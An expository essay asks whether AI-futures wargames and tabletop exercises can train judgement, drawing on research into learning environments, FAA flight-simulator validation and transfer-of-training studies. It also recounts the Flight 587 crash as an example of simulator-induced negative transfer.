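# Simulations, Tabletop Exercises and Wargames as Practice for Judging AI Futures

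## What practice needs in order to teach

Simulations, tabletop exercises and wargames let people practise decisions without facing the real consequences of a mistake. Airlines, hospitals, armed forces and emergency planners use them. Since 2017, researchers have also run them about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), with players representing governments and technology companies as AI grows more capable. They do this partly in the hope that players will get better at judging how AI might affect the world and how to respond. Whether players improve depends a good deal on what happens when they get something wrong.

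When a pilot levels off too late in a flight simulator and hits the runway hard, the simulator computes the impact from a mathematical model of the aircraft. Engineers have checked that model against a real aircraft in flight, so the pilot has good reason to accept the result. Now suppose an official playing a head of government in an AI exercise nationalises the country's leading AI company in the middle of a crisis. The facilitator, who runs the exercise, announces that the company's best engineers have emigrated and a rival state has pulled ahead. Real engineers might do that, but there is no record of such crises to consult, so the facilitator is giving an opinion. The official cannot tell whether the decision was bad or the facilitator just thinks it was.

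The example is close to actual practice. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about a race to build advanced AI. Facilitators had to make many rulings on the spot, and these varied somewhat between facilitators. The rulings differed on what happens when a state nationalises a company and on one of the subject's most central questions, how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be.

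### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have a fairly settled account of when experience makes people's judgement trustworthy. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets it out. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who often settle on a good course of action without comparing it with any other. Kahneman had started out assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he could tell who would do well, and he still felt sure after results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Coming from such different starting points, the two men expected to disagree about expert intuition, but they mostly agreed.

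In their account, skilled intuition is recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the expert recalls the answer. This requires an environment with cues that reliably go with what happens next, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A burning building usually shows signs before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many burning buildings. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but by going through particular cases with them, researchers identified a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature.

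The environment can be regular without being certain. Poker involves a lot of chance, yet good players reliably find better bets, and Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class. They put long-term political forecasting at the other extreme, citing Philip Tetlock's study in which experienced experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. An AI crisis probably contains some of each. There may well be learnable patterns in how ministers bargain, or in how an agency responds when another agency claims its powers. Predicting what AI systems will be able to do in several years, or how whole societies will react, looks much more like long-term political forecasting.

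Confidence is little help in telling these tasks apart, because people, including experts, are poor at distinguishing their sound intuitions from their faulty ones by how they feel. An analyst who gets plenty of feedback on short-term questions about a conflict may become just as confident about long-term questions, where feedback arrives late and can be interpreted in more than one way. So when players report feeling better prepared after an AI exercise, that is weak evidence that their judgement has improved.

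Feedback can also be quick and clear but misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would fall ill, and he was always right because his unwashed hands were infecting them. More practice would only have made him more confident. Robin Hogarth calls this a wicked learning environment, one where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind learning environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes to the actions that caused them.

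Hogarth and colleagues make the distinction more exact by separating the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random noise, and wicked if it differs systematically. For example, a personnel manager checking whether a hiring test works can look up how hires performed, but has no data on the people the test screened out. The pool of applicants may also change without the manager noticing. People tend to assume that the two settings match, partly because it is hard to know how to correct for information they have never seen.

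An exercise is a learning setting in this sense, and its lessons will have to work in the real world. The feedback in an AI exercise can look excellent to the players, because the facilitator answers each move within minutes and leaves little doubt about who is winning. A player who loses three games in a row after trusting a rival state has learned something solid about those games, but the speed of the feedback has no bearing on whether the lesson holds for real states.

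Simulation can still teach good judgement. Hogarth and Soyer deliberately built kind environments in which participants saw the outcomes of probability problems one after another. People typically get these problems wrong, but the participants' judgements became quite accurate. A simulation can also give people more experience in an hour than ordinary life would in years. But the designer of an exercise about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) doesn't know the true probabilities, which Hogarth and Soyer knew and could build into their simulations.

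### Looking real, being right and being useful

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the thing it represents. An electronic keyboard with weighted keys has higher fidelity to a piano than one with light plastic keys. The match can be physical, in how things look and feel, or functional, in what information people get and what they can do about it. A replica cabinet room improves the physical match but not the functional one.

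Validation means checking a simulation against data from the real thing, as a driver does informally when comparing a navigation app's predicted journey time with the actual one. Face validity is a weaker standard, met when a simulation looks realistic to the people who use it. A courtroom scene in a film can look realistic to viewers who have never been inside a court. Feinstein and Cannon (2001), in *Fidelity, Verifiability, and Validity of Simulation*, point out that words such as "plausibility" and "believability" describe only a perception of validity. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a beginners' guide from NATO Allied Command Transformation, includes a requirement that players find the results believable and relatively accurate. Players who don't will stop taking the game seriously. But their belief does not validate the results, especially when they have never seen the real event.

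Transfer of training is the effect of practice in a simulation on performance in the real task. Similarly, a tennis player who takes up squash learns it faster than a complete beginner would. With negative transfer, practice makes real performance worse. For example, a Londoner in Paris looks right before stepping off the kerb, a well-practised habit that works at home, but the nearest cars come from the left.

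Simulations can produce the same kind of error through details that seem harmless. *From Realism to Learner Engagement* (Pico, Evain and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical simulation in which a test result arrives after 2 minutes, when the real one would take 20. A trainee who learns to wait for the result may make decisions that suit the simulation but could be wrong in a real clinic, such as continuing to wait while a patient gets worse. This argument comes from teaching experience, not an experiment, but the mechanism is easy to see. AI exercises often compress time far more, fitting years of events into an afternoon, so a player could leave with a false sense of how long a law takes to pass or how much warning a government gets.

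Feinstein and Cannon distinguish representational validity, which is whether a simulation behaves like the world, from educational validity, which is whether practice in it improves real performance. People often confuse the two, but Feinstein and Cannon show that a simulation can have one without the other. A business game may model a market faithfully but be so complicated that students never see the relationships in it. In another game, students may learn the patterns very well even though the patterns are false, which makes the game "internally valid, but externally disastrous".

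Conversely, a crude simulator can train people well. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, reviewed 24 studies that compared elaborate medical simulators with simple ones. The trainees were learning to listen to the heart and lungs, perform surgical techniques, or manage emergencies such as cardiac resuscitation. Both kinds of simulator produced better results than no training. In nearly all the studies, the elaborate simulators had no significant advantage over the simple ones, and the average differences were 1% to 2%.

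That result may not hold everywhere. *The Effect of Simulation Fidelity on Transfer of Training for Troubleshooting Professionals* (Doozandeh and Hedayati, 2022) pooled 57 experiments with 1,481 participants learning to find faults in electronic and mechanical systems. Medium-fidelity simulators gave the best transfer overall, and low-fidelity ones the worst. Added fidelity helped only trainees who were already highly skilled, and only on electronic systems. The field has no agreed measure of fidelity, so the researchers made their own coarse division of the simulators into low, medium and high. Still, in both reviews, more realism did not reliably lead to more learning.

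Accuracy still matters. In these studies, the instructors knew the correct answer, because whoever sets up a fault-finding task knows where the fault is, even if the circuit drawing is rough. Researchers could then test whether the trainees' skill had carried over. Leaving out detail, as the simple simulators did, is different from teaching something false. An AI exercise with only a plain room and a stack of paper slips probably loses little by being simple, but nobody can yet say which of the lessons on the slips are true.

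### Formats and purposes

Exercises come in several formats, which differ mainly in how much the players' decisions matter to what follows.

- **Decision game.** Participants read a short prompt, say what they would do and explain their reasons to a facilitator. It takes an hour or two. Usually the decisions feed a discussion and have no further effect.
- **Tabletop exercise.** People in assigned roles talk their way through an unfolding scenario. One facilitator can often manage the whole event.
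- **Wargame.** People make decisions for opposing or competing sides, and the decisions change what happens next. The largest run for several days, need a team of adjudicators, and can take a year or more to plan.

The labels "simulation", "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" overlap, so an event's label is a poor guide to what its players experienced. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat all three formats as kinds of wargame and class Intelligence Rising as a tabletop exercise, although its teams compete and their moves alter the story. NATO Allied Command Transformation instead distinguishes exercises, which generally test how well participants follow their training and plans, from wargames, which encourage participants to make their own decisions and then deal with the consequences.

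It is more informative to know who decided the consequences of the players' moves, and on what basis. This process, called adjudication, can rest on an expert's judgement, agreement among the players, fixed rules or a computer model. Rules and dice can be more objective than a facilitator's ruling, as with combat tables that analysts derive from historical or engineering data. But if a rule in an AI game halves the chance of disaster when players adopt a safety programme, and no data supports that figure, the rule is only the designer's opinion written down in advance. Even so, fixed rules treat every player alike, which makes games easier to compare.

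An exercise can train its players, inform researchers, or test a plan. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) similarly divides games into those for education and training, for planning, and for informing leaders' decisions. Each purpose needs different evidence. Showing that an exercise trained people requires looking at how they perform afterwards, preferably in comparison with people who never took part. To show that it informed researchers, one would want reason to think that the players behaved as real decision-makers would, and that the result wasn't an artifact of the adjudication.

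Testing a plan can be less demanding. If two agencies discover during an exercise that each was counting on the other to shut down a data centre, the plan has a gap, even if the scenario was far-fetched. But a plan that survives an exercise has been tested with only one group of players and one adjudicator, and NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that wargames don't predict outcomes and can't validate anything by themselves.

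Success at one of these purposes is no evidence of success at another. The Ministry of Defence does expect a game built for one purpose to bring some benefit for others, which seems reasonable. It also quotes Francis McHugh, who wrote on war gaming for the US Naval War College in 1966 and advised designers to choose between giving commanders experience in making decisions and giving them information for decisions. The two purposes call for different designs. A teacher may stop the game, rewind it or steer the story towards a lesson, which helps the players but means the record no longer shows what they would have done unprompted. A researcher who leaves the players to make their own mistakes may get a cleaner record, but the players may leave without learning what those mistakes were.

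## How flight simulators are checked against real flight

Feinstein and Cannon distinguished whether a simulation behaves like the world from whether practice in it improves real performance, and aviation can check both. Engineers can compare a simulator with recordings of the real aircraft. Researchers can move trainees from the simulator to the aircraft and count how many more hours of training they need. A simulator's credibility depends on both checks. US law requires the first, and inspectors repeat it for as long as the simulator is in use, but researchers have done the second only occasionally.

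### Matching the aircraft

According to the National Academies' *Validation of Aircraft Flight Simulators*, a manufacturer's chief pilot, or one chosen by the regulator or the armed forces, used to try a simulator and judge by feel whether its controls, instruments, sounds and motion recreated the aircraft. This was better than ordinary face validity, since the pilot knew the real aircraft, but one person's opinion is hard for others to check. Engineers have since developed many numerical tests, and pilots now come in at the end of the process.

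The American tests are in *14 CFR Part 60* (2016), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules for simulators whose use counts towards a pilot's qualifications. The most elaborate are full flight simulators, which replicate the whole cockpit and which the FAA grades from Level A up to Level D. Each has a sponsor, such as an airline or training centre, that must show the simulator matches the aircraft.

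First, a test pilot flies the real aircraft through a planned series of manoeuvres while instruments record what happens. For each manoeuvre, the plan covers the pilot's control inputs, the weather, the aircraft's weight and balance, and anything else engineers would need to recreate the flight. The simulator's sponsor may not adjust the data to make the simulator look better. The sponsor may correct a known calibration error but must explain how.

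Engineers then start the simulator in the same condition as the aircraft and give it the same inputs. If the test pilot pulled the control column back by a certain amount at a certain moment, a computer program does the same in the simulator. The engineers plot the simulator's response over the recording from the aircraft and see how far apart the two lines are.

The same method can show where an error comes from. The National Academies describe a program that can bypass the simulated flight controls and feed in the recorded positions of the control surfaces (the movable panels on the wings and tail). If the simulated aircraft still moves differently from the recording, the fault must be in the model of the airflow, because the simulated controls are no longer involved.

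For each test, the FAA states how large a difference it will accept. In a normal take-off, the simulator has to follow the recording from the release of the brakes to at least 200 feet above the ground. Its airspeed must stay within 3 knots of the real aircraft's and its height within 20 feet. The nose angle and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) must each match within 1.5 degrees. The sponsor has to run the take-off test for both a heavily loaded aircraft and a light one. The landing test has similar limits and runs from 200 feet until the nosewheel touches the runway.

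Another test measures the phugoid, a slow natural oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly climbs and slows down, then descends and speeds up. The time for one full cycle must be within 10% of the real aircraft's. If the aircraft takes 60 seconds, the simulator must take between 54 and 66. The rate at which the oscillation grows or dies away must also fall within a tolerance. Pilots don't fly phugoids on purpose on passenger flights, but the test is revealing because nobody is steering, so whatever the simulator does over those few minutes comes from its equations.

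An engineer could in principle tune a simulator to pass each test and leave it wrong everywhere else. The FAA explicitly forbids a mathematical model that is correct only at the points the tests cover.

Some of the reference data is weaker than a flight recording. For stopping on an icy runway, the FAA accepts a calculation based on dry-runway tests and figures for how much ice reduces grip. Past the angle at which the wing stalls, it requires the simulator to show the correct trend but sets no numerical tolerance. For a new type of aircraft, a sponsor can get interim approval to use the simulator for training, based on predictions that the manufacturer has checked against a limited set of flights. That approval normally lapses after two years, and the sponsor must requalify the simulator using the final data.

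After the mathematical model has passed its tests, a pilot qualified on the aircraft flies all the tasks on the FAA's list for that level of simulator and confirms that the simulator handles like the aircraft. An FAA pilot assesses it separately. According to the National Academies, most of the remaining adjustments are to the motion and visual systems, which can't fully reproduce what a pilot feels and sees. The FAA then issues a statement listing the tasks for which the simulator qualifies. A simulator may be approved for practising engine failures but not sudden changes of wind near the ground.

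A simulator needs regular checks to keep its approval. The sponsor must inspect it at least four times a year, at even intervals, and complete all the applicable numerical tests over the year. The FAA normally reinspects it every 12 months, though a sponsor with a good enough quality system can extend this to as much as 36. A typical visit takes about four hours, in which the inspectors rerun 8 to 15 of the tests and spend the remaining time flying a sample of the tasks. If the owner moves the simulator to another site, however close, it loses its approval automatically. When a sponsor learns of relevant new data about the aircraft, it has 10 days to tell the FAA and 45 days to say when it will update the simulator, or why it won't.

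Designers of an AI exercise could copy the expert reviewers and regular inspections, but not the flight recording that every other step depends on.

### Counting the hours saved

A simulator could pass all these tests and still teach badly. Its students might practise the wrong things, or too little, and then need as many hours in the air as anyone else. To find out, researchers need an experiment, usually one in which one group learns only in the aircraft and another also trains in the simulator. They then measure how much flying each group needs to reach the same standard.

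Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for the US Air Force, sets out two ways of expressing the result. Call the average flight hours of the aircraft-only group C, the average flight hours of the simulator group X, and the hours that the second group spent in the simulator S. Then:

Percent transfer = 100 × (C − X) / C

Transfer effectiveness ratio = (C − X) / S

Suppose the aircraft-only group needs 10 hours in the air and the simulator group needs 5. Percent transfer is 50%, whether the simulator group spent 5 hours in the simulator or 50. The transfer effectiveness ratio accounts for simulator time. With 5 simulator hours it is 1.0, meaning that each hour in the simulator saved an hour in the air. With 50 it is only 0.1. If simulator practice made students worse, the simulator group would need more hours in the air than the aircraft-only group, and both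 measures would be negative.

The best-known worked figures come from the University of Illinois. Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, followed up an experiment they had run there in the summer of 1969. The students were learning to fly a Piper Cherokee, a light single-engine aircraft. Those who trained only in the aircraft took about 45.4 hours to reach private pilot standard. Another group spent 11 hours in an old ground trainer, the AN-T-18, and needed 9 fewer flight hours. Percent transfer was therefore 9 divided by 45.4, or about 20%, and the transfer effectiveness ratio was 9 divided by 11, or about 0.8.

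A newer trainer, the GAT-1, did better in the same experiment. Eleven hours in it saved 11 hours of flying, a ratio of 1.0. The two researchers suggested that students could count GAT-1 time hour for hour towards their required flying experience, up to at least 11 hours.

But a ratio of 1.0 over 11 hours is an average, and it doesn't show whether the eleventh hour was worth as much as the first. So in the autumn of 1971 Povenmire and Roscoe randomly assigned new students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the GAT-1, alongside their flying lessons. This let them calculate an incremental ratio, which compares each group with the one that had slightly less trainer time:

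Incremental ratio = (flight hours saved by the extra trainer time) / (extra trainer hours)

| Trainer hours | Average flight hours to pass the final check | Total flight hours saved | Ratio over all trainer hours | Incremental ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than five hours of flying. The next four cut flying time from 40.26 hours to 38.62, a saving of 0.41 hours, or about 25 minutes, for each hour in the trainer. The last four saved about ten minutes each.

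The decline may be partly due to the trainer syllabus, which began with basic control of the aircraft by its instruments. Students could learn this on the ground about as well as in the air, but once they had, more sessions mostly repeated what they knew, and the trainer couldn't teach them the rest. The flight hours could also fall only so far. Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that an instructor needed about 25 hours just to introduce everything in the final check, however fast the student learned.

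The incremental figure matters most when deciding how much training to buy. An hour in the trainer cost $16 with an instructor, and an hour in the Cherokee cost $22, so another trainer hour was worth paying for if it saved at least 16/22, or 0.73, of a flight hour. On the researchers' curve, the saving fell below that level between the fourth and fifth hours. A flying school that looked only at the average saving over seven hours, 0.97, would have concluded that all seven were worth buying.

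These numbers are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. They come from 46 students and exclude those who failed, who made up 7% to 41% of each group. Measured by the date of the final check, the differences between groups were very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0014). Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated when each student had reached the required level, using performance in earlier checks. By that measure the average savings were almost the same, but individual students varied so much more that chance could easily explain the differences (p = 0.29). The researchers attributed the smaller variation at the final check to the university calendar, which made slow and fast students finish at more similar times. I trust the falling pattern more than any single ratio in the table.

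The GAT-1 also replaced less flying time in the second experiment. On comparable measures, 11 hours in it saved 11 hours of flying in 1969 and about 7 in 1972. That could be chance too, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected a real decline. In 1969 the trainer was new and the instructors were enthusiastic about it. By the second experiment it kept breaking down, they had lost patience with it, and in the fine autumn weather they preferred to fly and keep the trainer for bad days. Some students got much of their ground practice after they had finished most of their flying lessons. A transfer ratio therefore describes a whole course, including its instructors and timetable, so a school that buys the same machine may not get the same result.

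Payne similarly advises researchers to avoid delays between the simulator and the aircraft, keep the same instructor for both, and remove anything else that might dilute the effect, so that they get close to the largest benefit the simulator could produce. That is a sensible goal for instructors, but everyday training will often fall short of it.

Random assignment also matters. General Aviation News' *Study confirms flight simulation benefits pilot training* (2024) reports that students who used a flight simulator at home earned their private pilot certificate with 5.5 fewer hours of flight training than students who didn't. That is about what one would expect from the Illinois results. But students who practise at home may also be keener or have more time to study, so they might have needed fewer hours anyway.

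### When more realism doesn't teach more

The reviews by Norman and colleagues and by Doozandeh and Hedayati gave little reason to expect more realistic simulators to teach more. In aviation, the longest-running argument has been over whether pilots learn more when the whole cabin tilts and shakes with the simulated aircraft.

*The Effect of Simulator Platform Motion on Pilot Training Transfer* (Vaden, 2002; journal version 2005) pooled the earlier experiments. Of the 11 studies it considered, only seven reported enough data to calculate an effect. On average, motion helped slightly (d = 0.16, where d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pilot trained with motion would outperform about 56% of those trained without it, compared with 50% if motion had no effect.

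Seven studies, some with weak methods, can't distinguish a small benefit from none. AVweb's *Simulator Training* describes the 2005 result as statistically insignificant, and the individual experiments it recounts are no more encouraging. In 1985, researchers at Ohio State University found that pilots performed the same with pressure from the seat alone as when their whole bodies were moved. In 1990, the Naval Training Systems Center reported on five experiments and found no significant difference in transfer. The question was evidently still open in 2012, when De Winter, Dodou and Mulder published a more comprehensive synthesis.

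The answer mattered to the US Army because it was planning its next generation of helicopter simulators. *Fidelity Requirements for Army Aviation Training Devices* (Stewart, Johnson and Howse, 2008), a review from the Army Research Institute, found that motion improves pilots' performance in the simulator, particularly that of experienced pilots, but found no evidence that the improvement carries over to the aircraft. A researcher who tested pilots only in the simulator would have concluded that motion improves training, which is a good reason to be careful with scores from inside any simulation.

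Pilots' opinions would have led to the same conclusion. Studies have consistently found that pilots prefer simulators with motion (O'Malley and colleagues, 2016). Stewart and colleagues think the Army should take that preference into account because pilots have to use the simulators, but they don't treat it as evidence of learning. Stewart and colleagues also describe a case in which instructors gave a cheap instrument trainer lower marks for effectiveness than the students who had trained in it did. Many of the ratings seemed to reflect how realistic the device felt.

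The evidence is thin because experiments that end in a real aircraft are rare. Stewart and colleagues cite a 1992 meta-analysis that found only seven for helicopters. In *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, Rantanen and Talleur found 19 studies of transfer from ground trainers to aeroplanes across 56 years, but had trouble drawing clear conclusions about how best to use the trainers. Aircraft are expensive to fly, and manufacturers focus on selling simulators rather than running experiments. When the armed forces evaluate a simulator, they usually have to fit the study around normal training, which makes it hard to keep the groups comparable.

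Researchers often use tests that are cheaper than real flight. Some train people in one simulator and test them in a more sophisticated one, which is called quasi-transfer. Others use only one simulator. *Cognition in the cockpit*, a 2025 experiment, had 30 student pilots in Quebec fly tasks in Microsoft Flight Simulator with written instructions, spoken instructions or both, and measured their performance and mental load. The results can help someone design a better lesson, but they don't show whether the students would fly a real aircraft any better.

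How instructors use a simulator seems to matter more than how realistic it is. Stewart and colleagues' review describes a trainer for refuelling the B-52 bomber in mid-air, which was very realistic for the early 1980s, with a detailed cockpit and full motion. At first every student got either five or seven sessions, and the benefit in the aircraft was negligible. Students who did badly in the trainer also did badly in the bomber. The researcher in charge then kept the same trainer but had students practise until they could hold contact with the tanker for three minutes without an error. After that, co-pilots training to become aircraft commanders needed 40% fewer flights to become proficient. This account comes partly from the researcher's own recollection, but it fits the review's wider finding that training to a standard works better than training for a set number of hours.

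Simple devices teach procedures especially well, such as starting an engine or finding the right page on a cockpit display. The student has to learn which controls to use, in what order, and what the instruments should show. A device that reproduces these correctly doesn't need a moving cabin or a view out of the window. Stewart and colleagues also suggest that a very realistic simulator may overload a beginner, who doesn't yet know which sights and sounds matter, although few experiments have tested this.

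The US Air Force built a course on this principle for crews of the MH-53J, a special-operations helicopter. Students learned each sensor or navigation system on the simplest device that would do the job, and had to show they had mastered it before moving on. They then practised as a crew in a full simulator. The new course replaced the 18 two-hour flights in one phase with 12 simulator sessions and 3 flights.

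A comparison became possible when the simulators were down for maintenance and some crews had to train entirely in the aircraft. After joining their units, these crews needed 50 to 60 flight hours to qualify for combat, while crews who had used the simulators needed 20. Nobody had assigned the crews at random, so other differences between them may have contributed. But the simulator crews didn't do better at everything, which makes the results more believable. The aircraft-only crews were better at flying the helicopter because they had spent more time doing it. The simulator crews were better at the procedures, which made up most of the job and which people forget faster than how to handle the controls.

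A simulator's simplicity becomes a problem when it leaves out what the student needs to learn. Pilots can lose track of which way is up when sensations from their inner ear and body mislead them, and a simulator fixed to the ground has trouble producing those sensations. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, one pilot estimated that training recreates such an illusion convincingly only 10% to 15% of the time. Visual illusions are easier to reproduce, and pilots found those demonstrations more useful.

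Stewart and colleagues argue that negative transfer, in which simulator training makes pilots fly worse, is rare outside the laboratory. Even primitive trainers have nearly always helped, they say, so buyers of a validated simulator from a credible manufacturer need not worry about it. That is reasonable for the uses that someone has checked. But the pilots who approve a simulator under the FAA's rules confirm its handling only within the aircraft's normal operating envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it ordinarily flies. An instructor can set up an exercise that goes beyond that range.

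## The simulator exercise before the crash of Flight 587

In the late 1990s, as part of a course on regaining control of an aircraft, American Airlines had its pilots practise in simulators how to recover an airliner whose wings pointed straight up and down. That position is far outside the range in which pilots approve a simulator's handling. One of the pilots who took the course was later the first officer, or second-in-command, on American Airlines Flight 587, which crashed in New York on 12 November 2001, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

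The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, concluded in *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) that the first officer's use of the rudder broke off the tail fin, and that the simulator exercise could have been one reason he used it that way. If it was, this is a case of negative transfer, which Stewart and colleagues consider rare outside the laboratory.

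### How the tail fin broke

The aircraft, an Airbus A300-600, took off 1 minute 40 seconds after a Boeing 747 and twice flew into its wake turbulence, the swirling air an aircraft leaves behind it. At the second encounter the aircraft was turning left, banked at 23°, and the wake would have rolled it about 10° further. The first officer, who was flying, could have corrected this with a modest turn of the control wheel, but he turned it sharply to the right and pushed the right rudder pedal. He then pushed the left and right pedals in turn, as far as they would go. About seven seconds after the first push, the fin came off.

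Pilots normally roll an airliner with the control wheel, which moves panels on the wings. The rudder, a panel on the tail fin, swings the nose left or right. Airline pilots use it mainly to line up with the runway in a crosswind or to keep straight after an engine fails. It can also roll the aircraft, but only after a delay. The nose swings first, the aircraft starts moving partly sideways through the air, and this sideslip makes it roll. The roll can continue even after the pilot has reversed the rudder pedals. A pilot who doesn't expect the delay may think something else is rolling the aircraft, and push the pedals harder to counter it.

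The loads on the fin reached about twice the maximum its designers expected in service and exceeded what the standards required it to survive. The NTSB found that the wake did not contribute to the build-up of sideslip. If the first officer had stopped pushing the pedals at any time before the fin broke, the aircraft would have steadied itself. The captain apparently blamed the wake too, because he was still telling the first officer to "get out of it" after the fin had broken off.

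### What the exercise showed pilots

American developed its course, the Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, in 1996. At the time, loss of control was the leading cause of accidents to large airliners, and most airline pilots had not been trained to recover from it. The first officer attended the classroom part in March 1997 and had four simulator sessions between November 1997 and December 2000.

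One exercise dealt with an excessive bank angle. The instructor told the pilot that the aircraft was taking off behind a heavy jet, in some cases a 747, and gave the usual warning about wake turbulence. The simulated climb began with a few light bumps. Then the instructor pressed a button on a touch screen, and the aircraft rolled about 10° one way and past 90° the other.

A quick pilot might have stopped the roll early and missed the practice, so the simulator ignored the wheel and rudder pedals until the bank reached 50° or ten seconds had passed. Control returned gradually over the next 1.3 seconds, while momentum kept the aircraft rolling. Pilots didn't know that the simulator ignored their inputs, and instructors commonly told them to react fast.

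Real wakes do much less to an aircraft as large as an A300. Pilots of large airliners filed few reports of wake encounters between 1988 and 1999. In those reports they usually estimated the bank at 30° or less, and never at more than 60°, and pilots tend to overestimate bank. The NTSB knew of no accident in which a wake had thrown a heavy airliner out of control, and American's managers hadn't expected one. The danger was more plausible for the smaller aircraft with short wings that then made up more than half of the airline's fleet, but A300 pilots flew the exercise too.

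A pilot could reasonably conclude from the exercise that a wake can turn an A300 on its side within seconds. Because the controls had no effect at first, the pilot might also learn to push them all the way immediately and hold them there until they worked. In the real aircraft, full inputs take effect much sooner. If the first officer expected little response, he may have thought the wake caused the violent roll to the right and pushed left to stop it. The NTSB points out that the exercise also involved a small roll one way followed by a large one the other way.

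In December 2002, six pilots from the investigation flew the exercise in American's simulator. They tried four recovery methods, ranging from partial wheel and no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104° and 107° for all four. Hogarth would call this a wicked learning environment, because the pilots got an immediate and dramatic result that had little to do with their actions. All six doubted that the gentlest method gave enough control to recover, although the aircraft had rolled hardly any further with it than with the others.

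The simulator was also inaccurate. At 240 knots, the pedals of the real aircraft should stop at 7.9°, but in the simulator the pilots pushed them to between 10.3° and 18.9°, and some didn't feel a stop. The simulator also couldn't reproduce the sideways forces that would have warned a pilot in flight that the rudder was having a powerful effect.

### How much the exercise explains

The NTSB states only that the exercise "could have" given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what a wake does to an aircraft. It attributes the fatal loads to his "unnecessary and excessive" rudder inputs, and lists the design of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of the course as contributing factors. Two board members voted against listing the rudder design ahead of the course.

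The best evidence that the course influenced the first officer comes from a captain who flew with him on a Boeing 727 in 1997. When the plane flew into another aircraft's wake, the first officer made rapid, full, alternating rudder inputs. The captain, who had never seen a pilot react that way, asked him about it, and the first officer insisted that the course had taught him to use the rudder like that. But he didn't have his first simulator session until November of that year, so he may have picked up the habit in the classroom, or already had it and found support for it there.

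Pilots received mixed advice about the rudder in the classroom. A booklet described it as the most effective roll control when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. On video, the instructor recommended applying a little rudder smoothly and warned against jamming the pedal down. American's other pilots were given the same course, and the NTSB concluded that this pilot tended to overreact to wakes. In a separate set of reports, pilots had used the rudder in 11 of 33 upsets, so using it at all wasn't unusual.

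The rudder design made overreaction easier. On the A300-600, the pedals move less at higher speeds. At 240 knots they reached their stops after about 30% of the movement the first officer had felt when he checked them on the ground, so he may have thought he was using a third of the rudder when he was using all of it. The pedals also needed less force than those of any other airliner the investigators compared. Airlines hadn't trained pilots on the shorter pedal movement. Most American pilots believed that below a certain speed the structure could withstand repeated full rudder inputs in alternating directions, but engineers had designed it for only one.

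Nobody can work out how much the exercise mattered, because the crash had many causes and there is only one pilot's case to study. There is much stronger evidence that the exercise taught something false than that this false lesson caused the crash.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA, reported that other airlines' courses had similar faults. It suggested that a simulator without motion, or even a simple computer display, might be better for making pilots aware of upsets, with "less danger of introducing incorrect information". American kept its simulators but changed the exercise. The instructor now puts the aircraft into the extreme position, freezes it, discusses it with the pilot and then hands over the controls. Nobody mentions a heavy jet ahead, so pilots can practise the recovery without learning a false cause.

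### The 2016 rule on stalls and upsets

In 2010, the US Congress decided that airline pilots should train for upsets and for full stalls, in which the airflow over the wing breaks down. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) sets out the requirements for simulators used in this training, and lists Flight 587 among the accidents in which poor simulation may have played a part. Airlines had until March 2019 to get their simulators approved for the training.

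Flight recordings of full stalls are hard to get. The aircraft manufacturer Embraer told the FAA that some stalls are safe to test only with a device such as a tail parachute, and that using the device changes the recovery engineers want to measure. An aircraft also behaves somewhat differently from one stall to the next, so there may be no single correct response for a simulator to match.

The FAA therefore set different standards for the simulation before and after the stall. Before the stall, the simulator must give the warning signs of that particular type of aircraft, such as heavy shaking, and engineers check it against flight data. The simulation must then continue until the wing's angle to the air is at least 10° greater than at the stall, so that it still works when a trainee is slow to recover. Manufacturers may build this part from engineering analysis, and it need only be "sufficiently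 exemplar" of the aircraft for pilots to learn the recovery. For example, if the real aircraft tends to roll, the simulator must roll too, but it doesn't matter whether it rolls 10° left or 20° right, because in either case the pilot has to learn to reduce the wing's angle to the air before dealing with the roll.

Where flight data are lacking, the FAA relies more on expert pilots, who must fly the simulation and judge whether it is representative. The expert must have stalled the same type of aircraft, or a similar one, and must know what the training will cover to test the situations trainees will meet. Airlines asked whether a pilot could gain this stall experience in another approved simulator, and the FAA refused. A pilot who has stalled only simulators can compare one with another but can't tell whether either behaves like the aircraft. If an operator can't find a suitable expert, which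 may happen with old aircraft, it can propose another method.

In one FAA study, pilots who had stalled a Boeing 737 assessed several stall models in a simulator. The FAA concluded that models built by analysis and checked by experts could support training, but the study didn't test whether trainees would recover better in a real aircraft.

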